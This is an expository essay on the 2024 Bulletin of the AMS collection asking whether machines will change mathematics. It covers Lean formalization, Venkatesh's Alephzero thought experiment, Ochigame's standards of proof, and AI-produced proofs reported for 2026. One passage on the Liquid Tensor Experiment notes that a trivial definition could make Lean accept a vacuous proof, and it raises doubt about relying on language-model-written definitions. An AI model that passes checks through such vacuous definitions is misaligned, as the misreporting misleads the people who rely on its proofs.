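# The 2024 Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society essays on whether machines will change mathematics

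## How the essays came about and the question Venkatesh posed

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* publishes expository articles for mathematicians who are not experts in the topic. Its April and July 2024 issues carried a collection of essays under the question "Will machines change mathematics?" Most of the authors were research mathematicians; a few came from computer science, philosophy, anthropology and cognitive science. Computers had helped mathematicians calculate for decades, but new software could also check a proof step by step, find patterns in mathematical data or write out an argument. The authors disagreed about how such software would affect mathematics, what gives a theorem its value, what should count as a proof, how much the machines would be able to do, and who should decide how mathematicians use them.

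The collection grew out of "Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research", an essay Akshay Venkatesh wrote in 2021. Venkatesh is a number theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who won the Fields Medal, perhaps the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2018. The Fields Institute in Toronto organizes a symposium each year around the work of a recent medalist, but Venkatesh asked for something different for his. "We have enough math talks," he said, as Benjamin Skuse reports in *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's announcement, *Public Opening of the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*, gives the theme as "The Changing Face of Mathematical Research" and the dates as October 17 to 19, 2022.

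Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022) that when he asked some colleagues what they thought of all this activity, their most common reply was to ask why these people weren't proving theorems instead. The participants came from several disciplines, and about half attended in Toronto and half by video. The number theorist Michael Harris collected nine of their reactions in *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium* (2022). Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney wrote there that people in technology like to ask what will happen, whereas people at the conference kept asking what mathematicians want to happen.

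Six people then edited the *Bulletin* collection: Maia Fraser, Andrew Granville, Harris, Colin McLarty, Emily Riehl and Venkatesh himself. The journal's chief editor, Alejandro Adem, credited Granville with leading the project in *A Note from the Chief Editor* (2024). Antoine Chambert-Loir's forum post *Bulletin of the AMS issue* (2024) lists most of the April essays. By subject, the contributions included:

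- on proof and its foundations, Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), Granville on proof in the time of machines, Michael Shulman on new foundations for proof assistants, and Johan Commelin with Adam Topaz on what mathematicians can borrow from software design;
- on what machines can do, Kevin Buzzard's *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (2024), Williamson's *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2024), and Ernest Davis on word problems and common sense;
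- on the values and habits of mathematicians, Venkatesh's essay, Harris on why automation compels his colleagues to reflect on their values, and Eugenia Cheng's *How Machines Can Make Mathematics More Congressive* (2024), where "congressive" is her word for cooperative;
- in July, Rodrigo Ochigame on how automation has changed proof, and Simon DeDeo's *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023).

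Avigad's and DeDeo's essays circulated as preprints the year before they appeared in print.

### The tools in early 2024

A proof assistant is a program in which a mathematician writes definitions and proofs as code and the computer checks every step. If the code compiles, the proof is valid. Formalization is the work of rewriting ordinary mathematics in this form. Skuse lists some landmark formalizations: the prime number theorem in 2004, the four-color theorem in 2005, and in 2012 the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups with a famously long proof. In 2022 a team formalized sphere eversion, the fact that a sphere can pass through itself and turn inside out without a crease. They used Lean, which has a shared library called mathlib and is the proof assistant most mathematicians in this debate have in mind. By early 2024 a proof assistant could certify serious mathematics,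 but people still had to supply the argument and do most of the translation into code.

Deep learning means fitting a many-layered neural network to examples so that it predicts new cases. Arguably its biggest success in pure mathematics by then had come in 2021, from the study of knots. A team trained a network on nearly two million known knots and a million random ones to predict a number called the signature, σ(K), from other properties of the knot. They then looked at which properties mattered to the prediction and narrowed them down to three: slope, volume and injectivity radius. That led them to a conjecture, which they proved:

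|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here c is a constant. The network contributed a hint about where to look and none of the proof.

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, can answer questions and write arguments, but they were weak at mathematics. In 2022 a commenter under Woit's post, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote that these models often sounded competent while making "freshman-like errors", and that a model with a correct argument in some sense didn't know it had one. Davis's survey in the symposium notes mentions a system that translated high-school competition problems from English into the code of a proof assistant, succeeding 25 percent of the time. But Adem opened the April 2024 issue by citing a Google DeepMind system, just described in *Nature*, that could solve geometry problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the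 main contest for high-school students. He thought it called for "some serious thought".

### Alephzero and the agreement on what matters

Venkatesh's essay imagines a much stronger machine than anyone had. He calls it Alephzero, written ℵ(0), after AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In the passage that Woit quotes, Alephzero teaches itself school and college mathematics and then works through every exercise in a well-known series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians everywhere download copies and run them on their own computers. Venkatesh then asks, "What happens next – in the subsequent decade, say?"

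In Venkatesh's set-up, everybody gets Alephzero, so no company controls it. He considers only the machine's effect on people and leaves aside whether it might reach mathematics that no person could follow. That would be "the proverbial tree falling in an unpopulated forest", in a line quoted by Alexander Gamburd (2026) in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*.

This second exclusion has become harder to maintain. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and Gamburd, writing shortly afterwards, knew of no person who had read it in full. He writes that it is now before a prize committee, and that people are being asked to certify it without having read it in full. He grants that people presumably can read this proof,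 but he expects later ones that they can't.

Venkatesh's essay, however, is mostly about how mathematicians agree with one another. DeDeo remarked in the symposium notes that a physicist can defend quantum theory by pointing at a transistor. Pure mathematicians mostly have nothing like that to point to, so what counts as important depends on what their colleagues will accept as important. Ochigame's symposium abstract, *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, describes Venkatesh as calling attention to the ways mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach consensus. One source of value is centrality. In Venkatesh's words, quoted by DeDeo, a conjecture gains value when it is "linked with many other questions of (prior) importance". A question therefore inherits importance from questions that already had it, so every new judgment depends on an older consensus.

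Another ingredient is status, which Williamson named as one of the essay's main themes. He admitted that he had never really thought of it as a driving force in mathematics before. Difficulty connects the two ingredients. Solving a problem that has defeated good people for decades is strong evidence of ability, and committees can use that evidence when they award jobs and prizes. The failed attempts also show which other questions the problem is related to. Mathematicians can therefore agree that a result is a big one without first settling what makes any theorem valuable.

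Easy proofs would upset this. If a downloaded program can settle a famous problem overnight, the solution is no longer much evidence about the person who ran it, and the time the problem went unsolved no longer indicates its depth. There would also be far more theorems to rank. The four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map if neighboring countries must differ, offers a small precedent. A computer-assisted proof appeared in 1976, and DeDeo's understanding is that mathematicians were less interested in finding a proof by hand afterward, even though the computer's was inelegant. This is only one case, reported secondhand, but it is consistent with the thought experiment.

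Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, argued at the symposium that a division of work in which machines prove things and people decide what is worth proving won't hold up. According to his abstract, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, a program that can't tell interesting statements from boring ones will be extremely limited in what it can prove. This seems plausible, since finding a long proof means repeatedly choosing which intermediate statement to try. If so, a machine as strong as Alephzero would already have a good deal of judgment, and people couldn't count on remaining the ones who decide what is worth proving.

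Peter Shor, known for his quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, wrote in the comments under Woit's post that almost the only sure sign of a worthwhile research direction is that it turns out to connect with other areas of mathematics. This test doesn't depend on difficulty, so it would still apply if proofs became easy to produce. But it works only in hindsight, perhaps thirty years later, which is too late for a student choosing a thesis problem.

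### DeDeo on impasse, error and aboutness

DeDeo, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, approached Alephzero from cognitive science. He predicts that automated proof will change how mathematicians judge the role of one result in another, how they make mistakes, and how they know what their theorems are about. He based this on mathematicians' own accounts of their work and general findings about how people learn, and ran no experiments on people using the tools.

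He uses himself as an example of the first point. He believes that the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures connecting number theory and geometry, is central to modern mathematics, but only because others have told him so. Such testimony must ultimately come from someone who tried to prove Theorem B, got stuck, and found that Theorem A got them past the difficulty. Experiments can't replace that experience. A scientist can measure how much a factor matters by removing it, but nobody can make the number of primes finite to see which theorems still hold.

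If machines do the proving, nobody gets stuck in this way. A formal proof records everything it depends on, but the record mixes deep results with trivial ones, and a very efficient proof might break the important idea into scattered fragments. Someone could compute a centrality score from the network of dependencies. DeDeo imagines mathematicians celebrating theorems for their scores and calls this "a kind of zombie mathematics". He doesn't expect it to happen, because curious people will always find something new to get stuck on. If he is right, difficulty affects more than status. Mathematicians also learn from it what matters, and better prize committees wouldn't replace that.

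DeDeo's second prediction is about error. Lean rejects an unjustified step as soon as someone enters it, while nonsense on paper can go unnoticed for weeks. DeDeo thinks the nonsense is often useful. One reviewer of his essay described assuming that an object exists, despite suspecting that its definition is wrong, doing the interesting part of the argument with it, and then repairing the definition to fit what the argument needed. Solomon Lefschetz's 1924 proof of the theorem that now bears his name was incorrect, but it still founded a field. DeDeo's reasoning is that people sharpen their mental models by making predictions that fail, so fewer failures would leave the models vague.

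At the symposium, DeDeo came across a rule of thumb called "conservation of difficulty", which he believed came from Venkatesh. Under this rule, a lemma that lets you prove things you don't deserve to prove is probably false. Machines don't need the rule, because a false lemma logically implies plain absurdities, which are easier to spot than a result that came too easily. DeDeo wondered whether the rule also helps form mathematical taste and guides the invention of new notation. If so, mathematicians who stopped relying on it would lose more than a way of catching mistakes.

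The argument about error fits proof assistants much better than language models, because language models write fluent mathematics that is sometimes wrong, which gives users plenty of errors to find. DeDeo hoped for machines that would let people be wrong in new ways. Whether finding a machine's mistakes trains a person's intuition as well as making one's own does is an important open question.

The third prediction starts from the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a key theorem by Peter Scholze in Lean. The theorem states that certain objects called Ext groups are zero. Commelin, who worked on the project, pointed out in Toronto that if the team had defined Ext groups to be zero, by malice or stupidity, the proof would have been trivial. Lean would have accepted it. So the team also published tests that let anyone check whether the defined objects behave as they should. DeDeo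 contrasts this with how mathematicians normally settle what a proof is about, which is to argue with each other and revise their terms until they agree. In his view, they instead run experiments on the code, much as scientists do on a black box.

DeDeo gets the idea of "glitching" from this gap between the code and the idea. A video game glitches when its code runs exactly as written and produces something absurd. In one game, the chain of a playground swing can launch a player into the sky, and in another, a player can walk through walls by holding up a spoon. DeDeo expects formal definitions to have similar consequences that are valid but that nobody intended. People might find them through obsessive play or through fuzzing, a computer security method that tries trillions of random but well-formed inputs. He admits that most of these finds might be dull. He had no mathematical example,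 so this is speculation for now.

### Venkatesh on concepts, 2025 and 2026

Venkatesh himself turned from the ranking of results to the concepts mathematicians use. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), he uses "concept" loosely for terms such as group, vector space or smooth function. People use concepts both to think and to explain things to each other. A good concept combines many ideas into one, so that people can hold a big argument in a small memory. Venkatesh claims that many concepts are part of mathematics because of the limits of human minds, and that machines with different limits may have little use for them.

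He illustrates this with an olympiad problem that DeepMind's AlphaProof solved. The task is to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only solution is a = b = 1.

Venkatesh's trained reflex is to work modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainders after division by p. The case that matters is when p divides ab + 1. He gives only an outline, but the details are short:

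1. Suppose p is odd and divides ab + 1, so that ab equals −1 modulo p. If n is one less than a multiple of p − 1, then aⁿ is the inverse of a, which is −b. So p divides aⁿ + b, and by the same reasoning bⁿ + a.
2. This happens for infinitely many n. Since the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, p must divide it for all large n.
3. Now take n to be a large multiple of p − 1. Both powers equal 1, so p divides 1 + b and 1 + a. Then a and b are both −1 and ab is 1, which contradicts ab = −1 when p is odd.
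4. So ab + 1 has no odd prime factor and must be a power of 2. Checking remainders modulo 4 rules out everything except ab + 1 = 2.

AlphaProof's solution works modulo ab + 1 from the start, which in effect treats all the prime factors at once. A number theorist can easily translate between this and the version that works modulo a prime. But working modulo a prime lets people reuse school arithmetic, including division, which isn't always possible modulo a composite number. The composite version causes Venkatesh "a certain amount of mental stress". Nobody has yet investigated whether AlphaProof has anything comparable.

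Machines, like concepts, can make a big argument manageable, so in Venkatesh's phrase the two "compete for a similar function". He mentions an appendix to one of his papers that builds an elaborate conceptual apparatus to find out whether a single sign is plus or minus. He likes the apparatus, but he and his coauthors wouldn't have built it if a machine could have determined the sign. He thinks such choices, made across a whole field, could change the language of mathematics so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would be "almost mutually unintelligible".

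He supports this with historical examples. The nineteenth-century algebraist Heinrich Weber, who calculated by hand, studied elliptic modular functions through a redundant set of three functions where modern textbooks use a single one, called j. At √−11 one of Weber's functions gives a root of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2, while the equation for j has coefficients of up to fifteen digits. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high-school teacher, used Weber's functions to solve a problem of Gauss, but mathematicians disregarded the proof until after his death. Venkatesh attributes this to imprecisions in Weber's work and Heegner's status as an outsider, and perhaps also to a style that had gone out of fashion. He says such episodes don't directly show anything about machines, only that mutual unintelligibility is a real possibility. In each episode people did the rewriting and other people could translate back, which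 might not be true next time.

By 2026 he was describing the risk in more personal terms. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports his warning that AI models could deprive mathematicians of the direct experience of understanding. That July he said on a panel at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that he wanted to "question the assumption that proof is the central activity". Doing mathematics felt to him more like storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Quanta Magazine published the panel as *Live from ICM 2026* (2026).

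Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed about the storytelling but seems to have drawn a different conclusion from it. In his view, mathematicians have always valued human understanding, proofs and the like were proxies for it, and new technology only forces people to examine those proxies. Fermat's Last Theorem interests him far more than Goldbach's conjecture because it belongs to a longer and richer story. Venkatesh, however, said it makes little sense to ask whether machines can do what mathematicians now value, because using machines will change those values very rapidly.

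If Vakil is right, the consensus that Alephzero threatens has a solid basis that mathematicians can rely on, whereas Venkatesh's view implies that they will be renegotiating it while the tools change. One case from the same panel favors Vakil's view. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University described how a GPT model had refuted Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. A week later, human mathematicians used ideas from that solution to settle the sum-product problem, a separate question, also in the negative. They could do so because people could read and learn from the machine's argument.

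## What should count as a proof once computers can check it

People could build on the refutation of the unit distance conjecture because they could read it. Several *Bulletin* authors considered the separate question of whether anyone has to understand a proof before mathematicians accept it. At the time, people still wrote nearly all proofs themselves.

### What proof assistants are for

In *Mathematics and the formal turn*, Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, expects new technology to keep changing how mathematicians work from day to day, as the printing press and the internet did. But mathematicians have always invented abstractions, solved hard problems, communicated precisely and tried to agree on which claims to accept. He doesn't expect that to change soon, and he thinks people who use technology for something else are probably not doing mathematics.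 Most of his essay is therefore a catalog of ways to do this traditional work better.

He starts with verification, which he finds most worthwhile when people doubt the original proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, for example, relied heavily on computation. The conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres in space is denser than the familiar stacked arrangements. Granville (2023) reports in *Proof in the time of machines* that a dozen referees worked on the proof for four years and would say only that they were "99% confident". Hales then led a team that formalized it. More recently, Thomas Bloom proved that any set of natural numbers with positive density contains a finite subset whose reciprocals add up to one. He and Bhavik Mehta checked the proof in Lean within a few months, in 2022, while the paper was still under review.

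Formalizers also find mistakes. The Kepler team made one major correction and hundreds of small ones. Another advantage of libraries such as mathlib is that people can revise them. If someone removes an unnecessary assumption from a theorem in mathlib, software flags the later theorems that no longer need it either. Nobody can go through every paper that used a fifty-year-old theorem to make the same check.

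Proof assistants also make it easier for many people to work on one proof. Patrick Massot designed a system in which a team writes an informal outline, called a blueprint, and links each step to the code. A colored graph shows which lemmas the team has proved and which are ready for someone to try, so a volunteer can pick one without learning the whole argument.

Avigad admitted in 2023 that formalization could be "a pain in the neck" and that most cutting-edge mathematics was still out of reach. At a meeting that February, he asked three panelists what challenges mathematics faced apart from the technology. Venkatesh and Emily Riehl talked about the volume of papers, and only Sophie Morel named correctness as a primary concern.

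### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Peter Scholze did have a theorem he was worried about. He and Dustin Clausen had been rebuilding parts of analysis on new objects called condensed sets, which behave better in algebra than the usual topological spaces. To bring the real numbers into the theory, they needed to show that

Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1

whenever 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1. Here M_p′(S) is a space of measures on a set S, and V is a kind of vector space with a notion of length. Ext groups record the ways in which certain algebraic constructions can fail, so the theorem says that nothing goes wrong. Scholze thought it might be his "most important theorem to date", and in December 2020 he challenged the people who used proof assistants to check it.

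Ordinary checking hadn't worked well. The proof combines several distant fields, and in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) quote Scholze as saying that he couldn't keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof. Study groups around the world were reading about condensed mathematics, but as far as Scholze knew, all had stopped short of this proof. Riehl quotes him on this in her slides, along with his admission that the proof "is not much fun".

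Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz led about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists in formalizing the proof. On June 5, 2021, half a year after the challenge, Scholze announced that they had verified the entire part he was unsure about. The team finished the rest on July 14, 2022.

Scholze, whom Avigad quotes at length, says he learned two things. One concerned a tool for computing Ext groups called a Breen–Deligne resolution. Nobody had an explicit description of it, and the proof that it exists uses stable homotopy theory, an advanced part of topology. The team gave Lean only the properties the argument needed. Commelin then realized that a completely explicit object also had those properties, so the proof no longer needed stable homotopy theory.

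Formalizing the proof also helped Scholze see why it works. He hadn't understood why he had to leave the real numbers and work with a certain ring of series. To formalize a standard result called Gordan's lemma, the team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry. That work showed him that the key step turns a non-convex problem over the real numbers into a convex problem over the integers.

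So a mathematician understood their own proof better after other people had formalized it in Lean. Avigad concedes that this may have little to do with computers, since spending enough time with any piece of mathematics can help. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from Lean and how much from a year and a half of expert attention. Still, a formalization team has to work through the unpleasant part, which a study group could skip.

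### Ochigame's standards

Avigad mostly assumes that a formal proof is a proof. In *Automated mathematics and the reconfiguration of proof and labor* (2023), the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame looks instead at what mathematicians have been willing to accept, and borrows two ideals from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Under the Cartesian ideal, a person studies a proof until they can hold all of it in mind at once. Under the Leibnizian ideal, the author lays out every step so that someone can check the proof mechanically, line by line.

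Mathematicians rarely achieve either. Many proofs are too long to hold in mind, and hardly any published proof goes back to the axioms. In practice people use weaker standards, which Ochigame spells out:

| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Post-Cartesian, for long proofs | A person understands the strategy and each part, and can follow it one part at a time | Many long research papers |
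| Post-Cartesian, for specialized proofs | For each part, some group of trusted specialists understands it | Fermat's Last Theorem |
| Post-Leibnizian | People can check every step, and could in principle derive it from axioms | Modern axiomatic proofs |
| Proof by exhaustion | A person understands the strategy and the program that checked the cases | The four-color theorem |
| Computer-encoded | A program checks every step from its axioms, and people understand or trust the encoding of the statement | The Liquid Tensor Experiment |
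| "Potential" | People trust the programs that built and checked the proof, even if they don't understand it at all | None that Ochigame knew of in 2023 |

In Ochigame's rough summary, post-Leibnizian standards determine whether a proof is valid in principle, and post-Cartesian standards determine this in practice. Mathematicians call a proof valid if they believe every step would pass a check, but they usually come to believe this by asking people who understand the proof.

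Ochigame had encountered no public objection to treating a computer-encoded proof as sufficient, but people disagreed about whether journals should start requiring such proofs. Ochigame predicted an intense debate if a machine produced an important theorem by a route that nobody could follow even in outline, but declined to guess the outcome. Many mathematicians see understanding as "the very point of doing mathematics", as well as a reason to believe the result.

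Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, defends the post-Cartesian approach to proof. He says the community accepts a sophisticated proof when experts appreciate the overall strategy and a specialist in each technique can verify the part that uses it. These readers restate the argument in their own terms, compare it with what they know and take away ideas for their own research. They also rely on what Granville calls robustness: well-used tools seldom fail, and a small change usually fixes the occasional mistake. He thinks formal proofs are fragile by comparison, because any error would cast doubt on much more. He likens a formal proof to a child who keeps asking "Why?" until the answers reach the axioms, and wonders whether a computer's verdict deserves more belief than "Because I told you so".

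Granville also distrusts computers themselves. He says commercial software has about one bug per hundred lines, and recalls that Thomas Nicely discovered a fault in Intel's Pentium chip when a number theory calculation came out wrong. He would like different programs, running on different chips, to verify every computer proof.

The proposal is sensible, but the danger is smaller than the bug rate suggests. Lean passes each finished proof through a small core program, so a bug elsewhere in the software can't by itself get a false proof accepted. Expert readers also miss errors. Granville mentions mistakes in the work of Vladimir Voevodsky and, to a lesser extent, Andrew Wiles that the community accepted for a while. Lean is stricter than a referee about whether each step follows. Granville's better argument is about what the referee learns.

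### Does the code state the right theorem?

A computer can't fully settle even the question of validity. In 2020 Kevin Buzzard, Commelin and Massot formalized in Lean the definition of Scholze's perfectoid spaces, which number theorists use to move problems from one kind of number system to another. The definition depends on so much topology, algebra and geometry that they wrote thousands of lines of code before they could state it. Lean could confirm that the result was a well-formed definition but not that it was Scholze's, so they had to compare their code closely with his paper.

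A proof assistant leaves people with less to judge, but they must still check that the encoded statement matches the intended theorem, because nobody can prove that a piece of code matches an idea in someone's head. How much they have to check depends on the theorem. A reader can quickly check the encoded statement of Bloom's result, which is about whole numbers and fractions, but the liquid theorem depends on several thousand definitions.

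Commelin and Topaz manage this with an idea from software engineering called an abstraction boundary, which separates how an object behaves from how someone built it. Mathematicians already do this when they prove theorems about all groups from the group axioms, without asking what any particular group consists of. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment the team worked as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as a definition of Ext groups.
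2. Write a specification, which is a list of properties the target should have.
3. Break the target and its specification into simpler parts.
4. Treat each part as a new target and repeat.

Lean has a keyword, *sorry*, that stands in for a missing proof or construction. It let contributors use Ext groups before anyone had constructed them, while Lean kept track of what was still missing. At one point the team had to extend the definition from single objects to sequences of them, called complexes. Results that used only the specification still worked, and Lean flagged those that no longer did.

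The tests that the team published for outsiders are specifications too. Commelin and Topaz compare them to the duck test: if it looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it's probably a duck. One example shows that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n, the integers modulo n, which rules out defining every Ext group to be zero. Another shows that Lean's real numbers form a complete ordered field. Any two such fields are the same up to relabeling, so this example is enough to show that Lean's definition is correct. Most of the others are only evidence, since a definition can behave well in a few cases and still be wrong elsewhere.

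Commelin and Topaz point out that subtle mistakes in formal definitions are rare when an honest mathematician writes the code, because the author has the right object in mind. It's much less clear that anyone can rely on this when a language model writes the definitions.

In *Strange new universes*, Michael Shulman (2024) sees people's lack of intuition about formal systems as an opportunity. He suggests that mathematicians could explore radically new kinds of mathematics by letting a proof assistant train their intuitions as well as check their arguments. Proof assistants have already done this in homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics in which an equality between two things behaves like a path between two points. He expects language models to make this easier by letting mathematicians write in something closer to ordinary mathematical language. DeDeo feared that instant correction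 would leave people's intuitions vague, but in Shulman's example it gave people new intuitions.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and sphere packing

In 2024 Buzzard began a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. After years of explanation by experts, Wiles's proof already meets the post-Cartesian standard for specialized proofs. A complete Lean version would also meet the computer-encoded standard, and it would be unusually convincing because people would have very little to audit. Commelin and Topaz remark that anyone who knows the usual operations on natural numbers can understand the statement, while the proof requires mastery of several fields. Lean would check the proof, which is the hard part for people. Since hardly anyone doubts the theorem, much of the project's benefit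 lies in the number theory that formalizers have to add to the library.

The sphere-packing quarrel was about this kind of benefit. Maryna Viazovska had proved that an arrangement called the E₈ lattice is the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, met with her and began a project to formalize the proof. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes what followed. The team wrote a blueprint, opened the project to volunteers in 2025 and welcomed code from AI companies. One of them, Math, Inc., contributed in November and then went silent. In early 2026 Hariharan learned that the company's proving agent, Gauss, had completed the formal proof.

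Poiroux, of Math, Inc., told Scientific American that "we didn't fully consider the consequences" and that he could see why outsiders might think the company had kept its progress secret on purpose. Hariharan's team had planned to use part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis. Gauss then worked on the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions, and Poiroux says the company gave it only the paper. The company's announcement, *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), uses the words "helped formally verify".

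Ochigame's standards gave no grounds for dispute. Specialists understood Viazovska's proof, so it met the post-Cartesian standard before it was formalized in Lean, and the code from Gauss met the computer-encoded standard. But Avigad calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless", because nobody doubted the result. The participants wanted to understand the proof better and to build libraries that others could use. AI-generated proofs tend to be long-winded and narrowly focused on the task, and the project leaders feared that nobody would bother to improve the code once Math, Inc. had declared the job done. The company has since promised to help revise it.

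This doesn't contradict what Avigad wrote in 2023, when he listed verification as one of many benefits. People used to get the others almost automatically, because they had to work through the mathematics to produce a certificate. Now a company can get the certificate without the other benefits.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

Both of those theorems had human proofs first. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence, or PSI, announced a machine-made proof of a statement that had been open for about 18 years. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured it while studying what quantum computers can do. Take a polynomial p of degree d in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1, and suppose that p always lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if the variance of p is at least some constant, then

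some variable has influence at least 1/poly(d).

The influence of a variable measures how much p typically changes when you flip that variable, and poly(d) means some fixed polynomial in d. The bound doesn't depend on n, so even with a huge number of variables, at least one has a noticeable influence.

The conjecture bears on quantum computing because if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the algorithm by repeatedly reading the most influential variable. If the conjecture holds, a modest number of readings is enough on most inputs. In that case, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

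PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) provides a complete formalization in Lean and says that the company's research system used instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a proof by the third day and then improved it twice, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Jim Halverson checked the proof further, and Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version. Independent review was still under way on November 8, and four researchers who had earlier proved a special case were studying the proof and preparing a shorter exposition.

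The proof meets the computer-encoded standard. To also meet the post-Cartesian standard for specialized proofs, it needs specialists who understand each part, and those four researchers were working toward that. They worked in a new order, starting with a certificate and then having to find out why the theorem was true. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a person already had the argument and wanted a computer's assurance. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong. This time, the certificate let readers study the proof without wondering whether it would fail too.

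Other machine proofs started out under the potential standard. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to understand almost none of the proofs. Tanswell and Berg (2025) had argued that a language model's proof is harder to check than a person's, so checking can't supply a justification that the proof lacked. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had similar difficulty with one of OpenAI's papers, which she found impossible to read without AI help. Lean answers part of Tanswell and Berg's objection, because the certificate doesn't depend on how well anyone follows the text. Moshkovitz was also giving talks on the proof by the end of the month, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Podcast about the Topic*.

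A proof's size may turn out to be a bigger obstacle than bad writing. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the news on November 20 that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without sleeping would take about 200 days. Specialists may well extract a strategy that people can follow without reading all the code, but anyone who accepted the theorem that morning because Lean had checked it was using Ochigame's potential standard.

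## How far the authors expected machines to get, and what happened

The *Bulletin* essays by Geordie Williamson, Ernest Davis and Kevin Buzzard mostly describe what the tools could do at the time, and they make only a few predictions. No machine was then close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, finished his essay in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The journal received Williamson's that May and Buzzard's in September.

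### When a neural network helps

Williamson had worked with DeepMind since 2020 and still found it hard to use deep learning in his own research. In *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* he attributes this to how sensitive many functions in pure mathematics are to small changes in their input. Engineers developed deep learning networks for tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, where the input is a long list of numbers and a small change, such as a slight blur, rarely affects the answer.

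Williamson's simplest example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. Flipping any one digit changes the answer. A network can learn the rule if it is trained on a large share of the possible strings, say half. But if the strings have ten digits and it is trained on only a tenth of them, it doesn't reliably get the rest right. Williamson and two colleagues also tried to teach a network the Möbius function, which depends on a number's prime factors, and had little success.

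Buzzard gives a similar example from number theory. The equations y² = x³ + 37 and y² = x³ + 38 look almost the same, but the first has rank 2 and the second rank 1, where the rank measures how plentiful the rational solutions are. A team led by Yang-Hui He had limited success predicting ranks from the equations. It got well over 90 percent right when it described the same curves by a few hundred coefficients of an associated function called a modular form.

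Williamson also found that how he presented the data could greatly affect how well a network learned. A permutation can be written as a list, such as 2, 3, 1. It has a right descent at position i if the entry there is larger than the next one, so this list has one at position 2. It has a left descent at the number i if i appears later in the list than i + 1, so this list has one at the number 1. For lists of 35 numbers, a network learned to find right descents within seconds, but after much more training it got almost no sets of left descents correct. Finding right descents only requires subtracting neighboring entries, while finding left descents requires knowing where each number is in the list. When Williamson entered the permutations as grids of zeros and ones instead, the network learned both equally well.

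Wrong guesses do little harm if people can easily check the final result. Adam Wagner used this to search for counterexamples. One conjecture concerned connected graphs, which are networks of n points joined by edges, with n at least 3:

λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's matrix of connections, and μ is the largest number of edges you can choose so that no two share a point. Wagner's neural network built each graph by going through the possible edges one at a time and including or leaving out each one. He generated many graphs this way, trained the network on those that came closest to violating the inequality, and repeated the process. The network eventually produced a graph with 19 points that violates the inequality. Anyone can check this by calculating λ and μ for that graph, so the number of failed attempts before it doesn't matter.

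### The knot inequality

The 2021 knot result was harder to get because the network's output wasn't an answer that people could check. The team, which included two topologists from Oxford and two computer scientists from DeepMind, wanted a link between whole-number properties of knots and continuous, geometric ones. They found one in the inequality mentioned earlier:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

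The symbols have the following meanings:

- K is a hyperbolic knot, which means that the space around it has a natural geometry with constant negative curvature.
- σ(K), the signature, is a whole number. To calculate it, you span the knot with a surface, turn the surface into a symmetric matrix, and subtract the number of negative eigenvalues from the number of positive ones.
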